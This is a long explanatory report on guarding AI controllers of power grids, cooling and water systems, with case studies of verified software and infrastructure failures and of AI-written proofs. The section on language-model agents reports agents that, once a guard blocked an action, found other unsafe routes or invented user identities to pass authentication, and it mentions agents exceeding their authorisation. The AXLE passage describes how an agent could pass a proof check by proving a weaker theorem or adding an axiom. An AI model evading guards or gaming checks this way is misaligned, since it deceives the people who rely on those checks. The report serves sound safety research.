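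A command filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. When the first tank stood at 8.8 m, the guard required a pump rate of at least 0.3, so the filter would change an AI command of 0.1 to 0.3. With several pieces of equipment, the filter usually minimises the sum of the squared changes to the commands, a standard problem called a quadratic program. If two pumps must together remove at least 0.5 m and the AI's commands are 0.1 and 0.2, the smallest correction adds 0.1 to each.

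For quantities that change continuously, the filter restricts how fast the plant may approach a limit. A common rule caps the rate at which the remaining margin shrinks at a fixed multiple of the margin, so the margin can get very small but never reaches zero. If the factor is 2 per second, a margin of 0.07 Hz may shrink by at most 0.14 Hz per second, and a margin of 0.01 Hz by at most 0.02 Hz per second.

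An AI trained without the filter may keep issuing commands that the filter has to correct, which can make the commands jump back and forth. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that training with the filter in place eliminated violations during training, improved the final performance and reduced this chattering. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn the filter itself, without first identifying an accurate plant model. The filter still has the form of a quadratic program, so they can formally certify its safety. Their results come from numerical tests, and a certificate about outcomes still needs some description of how the plant behaves.

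### Voltage and frequency

Damare and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons controlled the voltage of the solar inverter, the device that turns the panels' direct current into alternating current. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 V. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional type that adjusts its output in proportion to the deviation.

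To test the guard, the researchers replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the voltage would have passed its 494.4 V limit after an average of 130.2 steps without the guard. With the guard, the fallback took over after an average of 127.4 steps, at an average of 492.1 V. The guard therefore acted about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit and left about 16% of the permitted rise above 480 V unused.

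The neural network brought the voltage to within 1 V of its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on the configuration, while the fallback took 102 to 116 milliseconds. The guard never intervened in these runs, so it did not reduce performance. Always using the fallback would have made the response 42 to 52% slower. The researchers also attacked the network by slightly altering its inputs. At most 0.008% of attempts produced a command dangerous enough to trigger the guard, which switched to the fallback in time.

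The neural network ran on a computer off campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control period, so every command was one period late. The guard ran inside the simulator and compared each command with the current state, so the delay should affect performance rather than safety. Utilities could use this arrangement to run a large AI in a distant data centre, as long as the guard is next to the equipment.

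The proof applies to a simplified mathematical model, whose voltages differed from those of the detailed simulator by at most 0.21%. It also assumes that the guard receives correct readings, so it does not cover an attacker who also alters the guard's inputs.

Frequency is harder to guard because it depends on the whole grid. When demand suddenly exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents an ideal filter that provably keeps the frequency at every inverter within its limits, provided the inverters can supply the power it requires. This filter needs information from the whole grid, so the paper derives an approximation in which each inverter uses only the local frequency and its rate of change, and proves bounds on how far the result can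 deviate from the ideal.

The approximation was tested in a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid, where demand at three buses suddenly rose by a total of 525 MW. The frequency at each inverter had to stay within 0.07 Hz of its nominal value. It fell below this range at several inverters when the filters were not used. The filters kept it within the range at every inverter, both in a grid with five inverters and five generators and in one with seven inverters and three generators.

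Violations returned in two cases. In the first, the researchers limited the inverters' power. Two inverters could not supply the correction their filters required, and one of them fell below the frequency limit. In the second, the filter reacted too slowly. There were no violations with a time constant (roughly, the filter's reaction time) of up to about 0.012 seconds, which is less than one cycle of a 60 Hz grid, but above that they appeared and grew.

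*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change amplifies measurement noise. If two readings taken 10 milliseconds apart can each be wrong by 0.001 Hz, the calculated rate can be wrong by 0.2 Hz per second. Smoothing the readings reduces the noise but adds delay, which the filter can barely tolerate.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese placed their filters around conventional controllers, not AI. Their analysis treats the power each inverter aims for as an outside input, so an AI could choose it. But rapid changes in that input would loosen the bounds, so a guard would probably also have to limit how fast the AI can change it.

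### When the plant cannot simply stop

A guard's task is easy if it can make the plant safe by shutting it down, as it usually can by stopping a train. Shutting down a power grid disconnects customers, which is the harm the guard should prevent, so the fallback must keep the grid running, perhaps for hours. The proof that it can do so depends on reserves such as spare inverter capacity, stored energy or fuel. Someone has to keep those reserves available even when the AI could make money by using them.

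Aircraft have a similar problem because they can't stop in mid-air. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin et al., 2021) describes work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on a verified fallback controller for vehicles. The controller takes over in critical states, where only a particular action will avoid a collision. The laboratory was also applying the approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental aircraft inside a permitted test area.

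But the team recognised that the fallback and the primary controller can interfere with each other and impede the vehicle's progress. This could also happen at the tank with the slow pump. If the AI waits for cheap electricity and lets the water rise to 7.5 m, the fallback starts the pump and lowers the level slightly. The AI then regains control and stops the pump. Repeating this cycle would keep the plant safe but wear out the pump.

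Damare and colleagues reduce such switching by returning control to the AI only when the margin would last for several more steps at its present rate of change. This heuristic is acceptable because safety depends only on switching to the fallback in time. The Johns Hopkins team instead went back to verifying the neural network itself, and demonstrated this on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions.

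*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a guard's fallback doesn't return the system to safety. In a grid simulator, an AI could disconnect single lines or do nothing. A guard simulated each command one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would carry more than 98% of its limit. Malik also tested a two-level AI whose high-level policy chose from predefined safe options.

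| Test | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Commands blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal operation | AI alone | 164 | 92% | – |
| | AI with guard | 188 | 89% | not reported |
| Small grid after losing a line | AI alone | 50 | 121% | – |
| | AI with guard | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level AI with guard | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | AI alone | 200 | 88% | – |
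| | Two-level AI alone | 200 | 98% | – |
| | Two-level AI with guard | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

When the small grid lost a line, the guard more than tripled how long the AI kept the grid running. But the most heavily loaded line still reached an average of 114% of its limit, which contradicts Malik's claim that the guard enforces safety whatever the AI does. The guard checks only the next step, so it can accept a command that leads to an unrecoverable state. Doing nothing is also a poor fallback after a line has failed, because the remaining lines may overload unless someone acts. On the large grid, the AI alone did about as well as the two-level AI with the guard.

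These numbers are weak evidence. They come from a single-author preprint that still contains an instruction to replace its placeholder figures, and most of its results are averages over 20 or 30 simulated runs.

### Cooling and water

Cooling systems are easier to guard because temperatures change slowly and the existing controller can serve as a fallback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments, published in 2022, in which researchers and the building-management company Trane Technologies used an AI to direct the cooling of two commercial properties. The AI chose twelve target values and switched equipment on and off, while a trusted controller operated the plant. The guard used a prediction model with a pessimistic margin to exclude risky actions, and returned control to the existing controller if no safe action remained. The limits hold if the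 prediction model is right. These are among the few tests of a guard on real equipment, but the survey describes them as two field experiments, not as evidence of lasting use.

Data-centre studies suggest that correcting an AI system's commands works better than penalising bad ones in training. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a system that first imitated an existing controller and then had its actions corrected broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties, and it still saved substantial power. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a filter that uses a thermodynamic model and a quadratic program, and claims that it reduces violations but not that it eliminates them.

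Learned control attracts interest because it could save energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre. But the 2026 review of data centres also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes introducing AI control in cautious stages. Developers would build the guard in simulation, test it on a small physical system and then have the AI calculate commands in a real data centre without those commands being carried out. The AI would control a non-critical part of the plant only after these stages.

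Two studies from 2025 separately test parts of a guarded system for water networks. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) compares an AI that switches pumps in a simulated town with the network's default rules, which respond to the tank level. Over 20 runs, the AI kept the network more resilient than the rules did, and its behaviour varied little. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) tests a controller that is closer to a fallback. It plans pumping so that tank levels stay within limits for every demand error up to an assumed bound. On a model of the network in Randers, a Danish town, it kept levels within the limits better than two standard predictive controllers at a comparable cost. A utility could use such a controller as the fallback for an AI, but it would still have to prove that the system switches to the fallback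 in time.

### Agents that plan in words

A language-model agent usually issues a sequence of actions, and the sequence can be dangerous even if each action is acceptable on its own. For example, an agent at a waterworks may take either of two level sensors offline for maintenance, but not both at once. A guard that checks each action without a record of earlier ones would let the agent take both offline.

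*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for these agents. Most formal methods in the review use temporal logic, which can express rules about order and timing, such as "at least one sensor is always online". If a plan is fixed in advance, a program can track the state after each action and check the rule. One such tool, AgentProof, examined 18 agent workflows and found that 55% violated a rule requiring human approval. It checks workflows with up to 5,000 steps and decision points in less than a second.

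Most agents, however, choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one. If every action can either succeed or fail, a plan of 30 actions can unfold in about a billion ways. In their review, Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions. They consider runtime monitors the most mature approach. Monitors avoid the problem by checking actions as they come, but their guarantees, like that of Malik's guard, cover only one step or a short horizon.

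Errors can also enter through the rules if a language model writes them. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better, but a checker can't detect a mistranslated rule. If "at least one sensor is always online" becomes "at least one sensor is eventually online", the checker will approve a plan that leaves the plant without a reading for an hour.

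Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After the guard blocked one action, agents found other unsafe routes or invented user identities to pass an authentication check.

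Agent-C, a second system in the review, had a better result. It steers the model towards a permitted action as the model writes a command. With GPT-5, rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that much of the loss comes from refusing a command without offering an alternative. But each finding rests on a single study in a narrow field, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

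The agents' workarounds are a reason to put infrastructure guards at the equipment. An agent that can't change a pump rate directly might instead change a set-point, an alarm limit or next week's schedule, and a guard that checks only one of the agent's software tools would miss changes made through the others. A guard at the pump would check every command sent to the pump, whichever tool it came through.

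A rejected command also does less harm at a plant with a verified fallback, because the fallback can keep the water within its limits while the agent tries again. Many jobs that operators would like to give an agent have no such fallback. For example, if the guard rejects an agent's next step in restoring power after a blackout, customers remain without electricity until the agent or a person finds a safe step.

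## How verified systems and infrastructure have fared in service

Researchers have tested most of the guards and neural controllers described so far only in simulation. Conventional software has a longer record. Verified programs have controlled driverless trains since 1998, and professional hackers have spent weeks trying to take over verified aircraft. Official inquiries into blackouts and similar failures also usually contain enough detail to work out what a proof would have had to show beforehand and whether that would have helped.

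### Driverless trains

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, whose trains have no drivers, opened in October 1998. The developers of its safety-critical software used the B method. They began with a short abstract model, refined it in steps until it was detailed enough to run, and proved each step correct.

Door control is a simple example. The first model records only whether the train is moving and whether its doors are open, and it has one rule: while the train is moving, the doors are closed. Two of its operations could break this rule:

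- Start, which requires closed doors and sets the train moving
- Open, which requires a stationary train and opens the doors

The developer proves that each operation keeps the rule true. If Start lacked its condition, the proof would fail, because the train could leave with its doors open. The next model replaces "moving" with something a computer can measure, such as the speed of the wheels, and the developer proves that this new model never does anything the first one forbids. After enough of these steps, a program can translate the last model into ordinary code.

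The proofs depend on the assumption that a train is stationary when its wheel speed is 0. If the wheels lock and the train slides, the sensor reads 0 and the doors may open, even though every proof is still valid.

The models for line 14 of the Paris Metro ran to over 110,000 lines, from which the developers generated 86,000 lines of Ada code. After the proofs, nobody detected a bug in validation, in tests on the line or in the first decade of service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2009. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability, but the company has an interest in the claim because it sells the main software tool for the B method.

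The operator, RATP, has a comparison of formal proof and testing on the same software, which is better evidence than a long record without failures. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports on SACEM, a train control system from 1989. Engineers worked backwards from the finished system to a formal description and then attempted the proofs. They found 10 unsafe bugs that the usual test-based process had missed. On line 14, RATP could then drop two stages of testing, and the software needed no further release after it went into service.

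Alstom and Siemens, which supply much of the world's metro equipment, went on to use the B method for other lines and reuse their models from one metro to the next. Haxthausen and Lecomte, in a retrospective on formal methods in railways, also discuss the verification of interlockings, the systems that stop signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. (Lecomte works for CLEARSY.)

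Railways are unusually well suited to formal proof. A train moves along a known track, has a finite number of possible routes, and can usually respond to uncertainty by braking. The software on line 14 also follows fixed rules that people wrote down, which could be refined into code through a chain of models. A neural network that has learned to drive a train from examples has no such chain.

### A verified kernel

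The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program on the computer may do. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a team in Australia built and verified a small kernel called seL4. The team proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, that it enforces the rules about which program may access what, and that it can be configured to keep programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other. A further proof showed that the compiled program behaves like the source code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, although the hardware still does.

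The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and research on the proof tools took nine. Sending a message from one program to another takes 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 a similar unverified kernel needs.

Smaller programs take less effort, as these figures from Fisher and colleagues show:

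| System | What it does | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13, without the tools |
| CertiKOS | Lets several operating systems share a computer | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC | Protects messages against tampering | 407 | 14,400 | not reported |
| RockSalt | Checks programs before a browser runs them | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |

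RockSalt, in the last row, is close to what a waterworks would need if it let an AI write control programs. It accepts only programs of a form it can check, like the gatekeeper that admits only tables of pump rates. A large utility or its supplier could afford the one to two person-years of work such a checker takes, even without AI to write the proofs.

Much of the work on seL4 went into stating what "correct" means. A compiler's requirement can be stated in one sentence, since the compiled program must behave as the source code does. A kernel offers many interacting services, and Fisher and colleagues say that nobody can write down its correct behaviour concisely. The guard for the water tank is more like the compiler, because its specification is two formulas.

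### Aircraft under attack

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded HACMS to find out whether proofs could protect vehicles from remote attackers. At the start, a team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack each vehicle, with access to its documents and source code. They took control of a small quadcopter in mid-flight and crashed the legitimate operator's computer.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and they proved that:

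- it has none of the memory errors that attackers often exploit
- it drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials
- every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors

The hackers had another six weeks with the new version and couldn't break in.

The next test resembled the problem of an untrusted AI. The researchers added a camera program running on Linux, both unverified, and used seL4 to confine them to their own partition. They gave the hackers administrator rights inside that partition, so they could run any code there. An attack during a flight destroyed the camera program, but everything needed for flying kept working. Boeing configured an uncrewed helicopter big enough to carry two pilots in a similar way, and the hackers failed there too.

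Finally, the researchers added a verified guard that overrides other software to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. In a demonstration, neither a malicious maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave the area.

This DARPA programme is probably the best practical precedent for putting verified software around an AI. The proof of separation does not depend on what runs in the partition, so it would cover a language model as well as a camera program. However, the attacks were tests that lasted a few weeks each. Physical attacks were out of scope, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. The article is also partly DARPA's own account.

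None of the three properties proven for the quadcopter concerns how well it flies. The evidence for the helicopter's handling was that its safety pilot noticed no difference. An operator with valid credentials could still crash either aircraft.

HACMS also included studies of possible military uses, such as the screens ship crews use to supervise on-board equipment, which resemble those in a waterworks control room. But the verified parts in all of these cases were conventional software. The proofs about neural controllers discussed earlier have no comparable record.

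### Bugs next to the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. The researchers read the code and documentation, disturbed the network and file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

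They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools, two of which could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs
- 2 in the specifications

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reported 16 bugs in three verified systems. Several could crash a server or return wrong data. None were in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking. Mature unverified systems have many bugs in those same protocols, so this is strong evidence that the proofs worked.

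One of the 11 came from assuming that a request always arrives from the network in one piece. The same mistake could defeat the water tank's guard. If the sensor sends "8.8" but the network splits the text and the connecting code passes on only the "8", the guard lets the pump stay off and the tank can overflow, as with the sensor that read too low.

Tests on compilers gave a similar result. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr, a programming language researcher, used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in various C compilers. Some of the bugs were in CompCert, which has a correctness proof. They lay in an unverified front part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Testing the verified middle part for about six years of computing time found no case where it produced wrong code.

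Testing should therefore concentrate on the unverified code around the verified parts. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this purpose that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The code at fault was only a few hundred lines in each system. Still, the three systems were prototypes, and a commercial product with more users and more testing might have fewer such bugs.

### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

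On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, three high-voltage lines in Ohio had gone out of service after touching trees. The utility FirstEnergy didn't notice, because the alarm system in its control room had stopped working.

The Register (2004) reports that GE, the supplier, found that two processes in the alarm software could write to the same data at the same time, a fault called a race condition. For example, if a list contains seven alarms and two processes each try to add one, both may read that the next free place is number 8 and write there. The second alarm then replaces the first, so operators never see the first.

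The fault appears only if the second process reads the list before the first has finished writing. In GE's software, this could happen only within a few milliseconds. Two processes of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and each test run tries one of them. GE's engineers reproduced the crash about eight weeks after the blackout, and they had to slow the software with artificial delays to do it.

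Verification could have removed this fault by proving that two processes never write to the alarm data at once. This is a property of the software alone, so the proof needs no model of the grid, and verification tools are good at checking every possible order of steps. The proof wouldn't have covered a failed disk or a broken connection, which can also silence an alarm system without operators noticing, because they see no alarms on a normal day either. A second computer that sends a test alarm every minute and warns the operators if it doesn't appear would catch most of these faults, whatever their cause.

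A working alarm would have given the operators a chance to act, but it is less clear whether it would have prevented the blackout. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have stopped the outage by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American reliability organisation, does not count the alarm failure as a cause. It attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, such as failing to keep trees away from the lines. The first of the investigators' 46 recommendations was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules.

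### Valid commands in Ukraine

In December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to roughly 225,000 customers for several hours. They worked through the companies' own control systems, so the equipment received valid commands. A proof that the breakers obey every authorised command and ignore all others would have remained true throughout the attack without preventing it. The message check on the HACMS quadcopter wouldn't have helped either, because the intruders' commands were well formed and came from an accepted source.

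The missing property is a limit on what commands can do, whoever sends them. For example, a guard could let a control room disconnect at most 50 MW of customers in any ten minutes. Enforcing this limit only requires adding up the load behind each breaker, and the proof is simple. The guard must also be isolated from intruders, which is the kind of separation seL4 provides.

But this guard would have blocked the remedy in Ohio, where the utility needed to disconnect a large area quickly. The guard could allow larger disconnections in an emergency, when its own measurements show an overloaded line or a falling frequency. Someone would then have to list every emergency in which operators might need to cut off many customers, and that list may be incomplete. It is easy to prove that the guard enforces its limit, but choosing the limit requires judging whether it is worse to block a necessary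 disconnection or to allow a harmful one.

An AI agent with an operator's credentials could do the same damage as an intruder. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their authorisation.

### One flight plan, two computers

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans for UK airspace. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

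The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. An airline's plan lists some of the points on the route, and the European agency Eurocontrol adds more before passing it on. The UK software then has to find the part of the route that crosses UK airspace. It accepts an exit point only if the point also appears in the airline's original plan. This is what it did:

1. It found where the route entered UK airspace.
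2. It tried two possible exit points and rejected both, because Eurocontrol had added them.
3. It tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. Eurocontrol had added this point too, but the original plan contained another DVL, which was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software compared only the codes, so it accepted the match.
4. It concluded that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

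The software detected that this was impossible and shut itself down to keep wrong data from reaching the air traffic controllers. The backup, which ran the same software, took over, received the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

NATS, the company that runs the UK's air traffic control, had described the correct logic in a design guide but hadn't turned each step into a formal requirement, and the programmers missed the relevant step. NATS says that nobody could have tested every combination, and that the system had handled over 15 million plans since September 2018. That record is weaker than it sounds, because a system that fails at random once every 20 months on average still has about a 5% chance of running for five years without a failure.

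Someone could have tried to prove that, for every valid flight plan, the exit comes after the entry. The proof would have failed and produced a plan with two identical codes as a counterexample, which would have exposed the missing logic. Like the alarm software's property, this one needs no model of the physical world. But whoever writes it has to define the exit as a place and not just a code, or they may repeat the programmers' mistake.

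A broader property, that no single flight plan can stop automatic processing, would have protected the service even if nobody had thought about duplicate codes. The system lacked this property partly by design. NATS argued that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was faulty or many, and the supplier explained that losing a message is dangerous because later messages may amend it. The design therefore prioritized correct data over continued service. By that standard it worked, since the CAA panel found no safety incidents that day. Engineers could probably have proved that the software never passes impossible routes to controllers, but that proof would not have kept passengers from being stranded.

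The repair took six hours, partly because of a second fault in the interaction between two programs that each worked as designed. One program kept every message in a queue until the flight plan software confirmed that it had processed the message. The flight plan software shut down before it could confirm, so each time the engineers restarted it, it read the same plan from the front of the queue and shut down again. The engineers contacted the supplier only after more than four hours, and the supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Using a tool to check every state of a small model of the two programs could have revealed this loop before the system went into service.

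The case also has lessons for backing up AI controllers. The UK system's two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protects against fire and hardware faults but not against errors in the software they share. Two copies of a neural network have the same weakness, because they give the same wrong answer to the same input. The final fallback, typing in flight plans by hand, may be safe but hardly replaces the service, because it handles only about 60 plans an hour, or 7 to 8% of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. NATS estimated that staffing manual entry to reach 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year.

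### Too much voltage in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. A 49-member expert panel attributed it to many interacting factors (ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, 2026). The central problem was excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout of this kind.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow in an AC grid that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and some equipment lowers the voltage by absorbing it. Generators help keep the balance, but they disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. If a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further, and more generators may disconnect.

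According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its AC connections to France and Morocco.

Several weaknesses had made this possible:

- Renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If the ratio is 0.2, a plant that cuts its output from 100 to 50 MW also cuts its absorption from 20 to 10 units, even if the voltage is already too high.
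- Operators had to switch on by hand the large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Earlier that day, the operators had successfully calmed oscillations in the grid, but the measures they used also raised the voltage.
- Many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid.
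- Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. This left little margin before generators disconnected.

The automatic defence plans responded by disconnecting customers. Disconnection is the right response when there is too little generation, but it couldn't stop the voltage from rising. It may have made matters worse, because customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power. As with the guard in Malik's grid simulation, the fallback was meant for a different problem from the one that occurred.

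The property to prove is that losing any one plant never raises the voltage to the level at which others disconnect. Suppose plants disconnect at 110% of the normal voltage and the loss of any one of them raises it by 2 percentage points. Checking the property then takes one addition. If the grid may run at up to 109%, the property fails, because the first loss can bring the voltage to 111% and start a cascade. It holds with a limit of 107%, because the voltage reaches at most 109%. An attempt to prove this property for Spain might therefore have drawn attention to the narrow margin between the operating limit and the level at which plants disconnect.

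To apply the calculation to a real grid, engineers need to know how each plant responds and when it disconnects. They would presumably have used the settings in the rules, but many plants had different ones. Small generators, such as home solar systems, also disconnected, and the panel could only estimate how much generation was lost that way. A valid proof based on the official settings could therefore have been wrong about the grid as it was that day.

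Better software alone wouldn't have been enough either. Even if an AI or a verified controller had recognised the danger at 12:32, it would still have needed coils it could switch on without waiting for a person, and plants that could respond to voltage. ENTSO-E recommends changes of this kind and says they are already technically feasible.

### Which proofs would have helped

No learned controller contributed to the first three failures, and ENTSO-E's panel lists none among the causes of the fourth. This doesn't count in favour of learned controllers, because AI in power grids still mostly advises people and has had few chances to cause a blackout.

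These cases also can't provide a failure rate for either verified or unverified systems. This section includes the blackouts and the air traffic failure because they were large enough for an official inquiry, and line 14 is well known partly because the seller of a verification tool advertises it. A fair comparison would need the number of similar systems with and without proofs, their years in service and all their failures, including small ones. The cases can still show which kinds of property were missing.

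| Case | Missing property | Could someone have proven it? | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Two processes never write to the alarm data at once | Yes, from the software alone | A working alarm, but operators would still have had to act |
| Ukraine, 2015 | A control room can't disconnect more than a set amount of load in a given time | Yes, once someone has chosen the limit | A smaller outage, at the risk of blocking a necessary disconnection |
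| UK air traffic, 2023 | For every valid flight plan, the exit from UK airspace comes after the entry | Yes, from the software alone | No failure that day |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | No single flight plan can stop automatic processing | Only after a redesign | Continued service, even with faults nobody had foreseen |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Losing one plant never raises the voltage enough to disconnect others | Only relative to a grid model with the plants' real settings | A warning about the narrow margin; prevention also required new equipment and rules |

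## Demonstrations of proofs written by AI

A proof could have ruled out the software faults behind the lost alarms in Ohio and the failed flight plan in Britain, but such proofs have taken a lot of work. The proof for the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years. In late 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI agents had proven security properties of widely used encryption software in four weeks, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude had produced proofs about 123 software libraries. Both projects dealt with conventional programs, but they matter for infrastructure because an AI controller depends on many such programs, including the guard that checks its commands and the network software that carries them.

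### Why an untrusted model can write a trustworthy proof

These projects follow roughly the same steps:

1. People and language models write a specification of what the program must do.
2. AI agents split the claim into many smaller ones and write a proof of each in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq.
3. The proof assistant checks every step with a small program, its kernel. If a step doesn't follow, the agents receive an error message and try again.
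4. People review the specification and the assumptions, but they don't need to read the proof.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, regardless of where the answer came from. In the same way, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) argues that AI agents add nothing to the trusted base, because Lean checks all their proofs independently.

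The specification stays in the trusted base. For the water tank, the statement to prove would be that, for all numbers h, d and u,

if 1 ≤ h ≤ 9, 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.5 and max(0, h − 8.5) ≤ u ≤ min(1, h − 1), then 1 ≤ h + d − u ≤ 9.

The operator could ignore an agent's proof of this statement, however long it was. But suppose the model that wrote the statement made a sign error and put 0 ≤ d ≤ −0.5. No inflow d meets that condition, so the statement is true whatever comes after "then". An agent could equally prove that the tank never overflows even without a pump. The kernel would accept either proof, because both are valid.

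An agent can also pass a careless check without proving the intended statement. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, warns that a file can compile even if it proves a weaker theorem or adds a new axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. An agent that can't prove the tank claim could prove it for d = 0 only, or add "the tank never overflows" as an axiom. AXLE's stricter check compares the result with a separately stored statement. This check relies on the kernel having checked everything in the file, so it doesn't catch unchecked results inserted with Lean's programming features. Other tools offer stronger checks.

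Lean itself can contain bugs. The Ethereum Foundation, which uses Lean for proofs about processor instructions, points out that a bug in the part that translates human-readable Lean for the kernel could lead the kernel to verify the wrong statement. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a news aggregator page, mentions a kernel bug in summer 2026 that briefly let a false proof about a famous open problem pass. A second checker, written by different people, would reduce this risk.

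### Signal's encryption library

Signal is a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system had verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions.

The proof concerns libsignal, the library that implements the protocol, after compilation for 64-bit Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes two parts:

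- about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol
- about 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled instructions behave as specified

The proof has to cover both the protocol and the program, because a protocol might correctly demand a new key for every message while the program sometimes mistakenly uses the same key twice. As in the seL4 proof, working on the compiled code also means the result doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

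According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover how two people first agree on a key and how they later change it. One property limits the damage from a temporary break-in. An intruder who copies the key for message 100 can't work out the key for message 99, and once the two devices have exchanged fresh random values, the copied key no longer opens new messages. This doesn't help while the intruder is still on the device.

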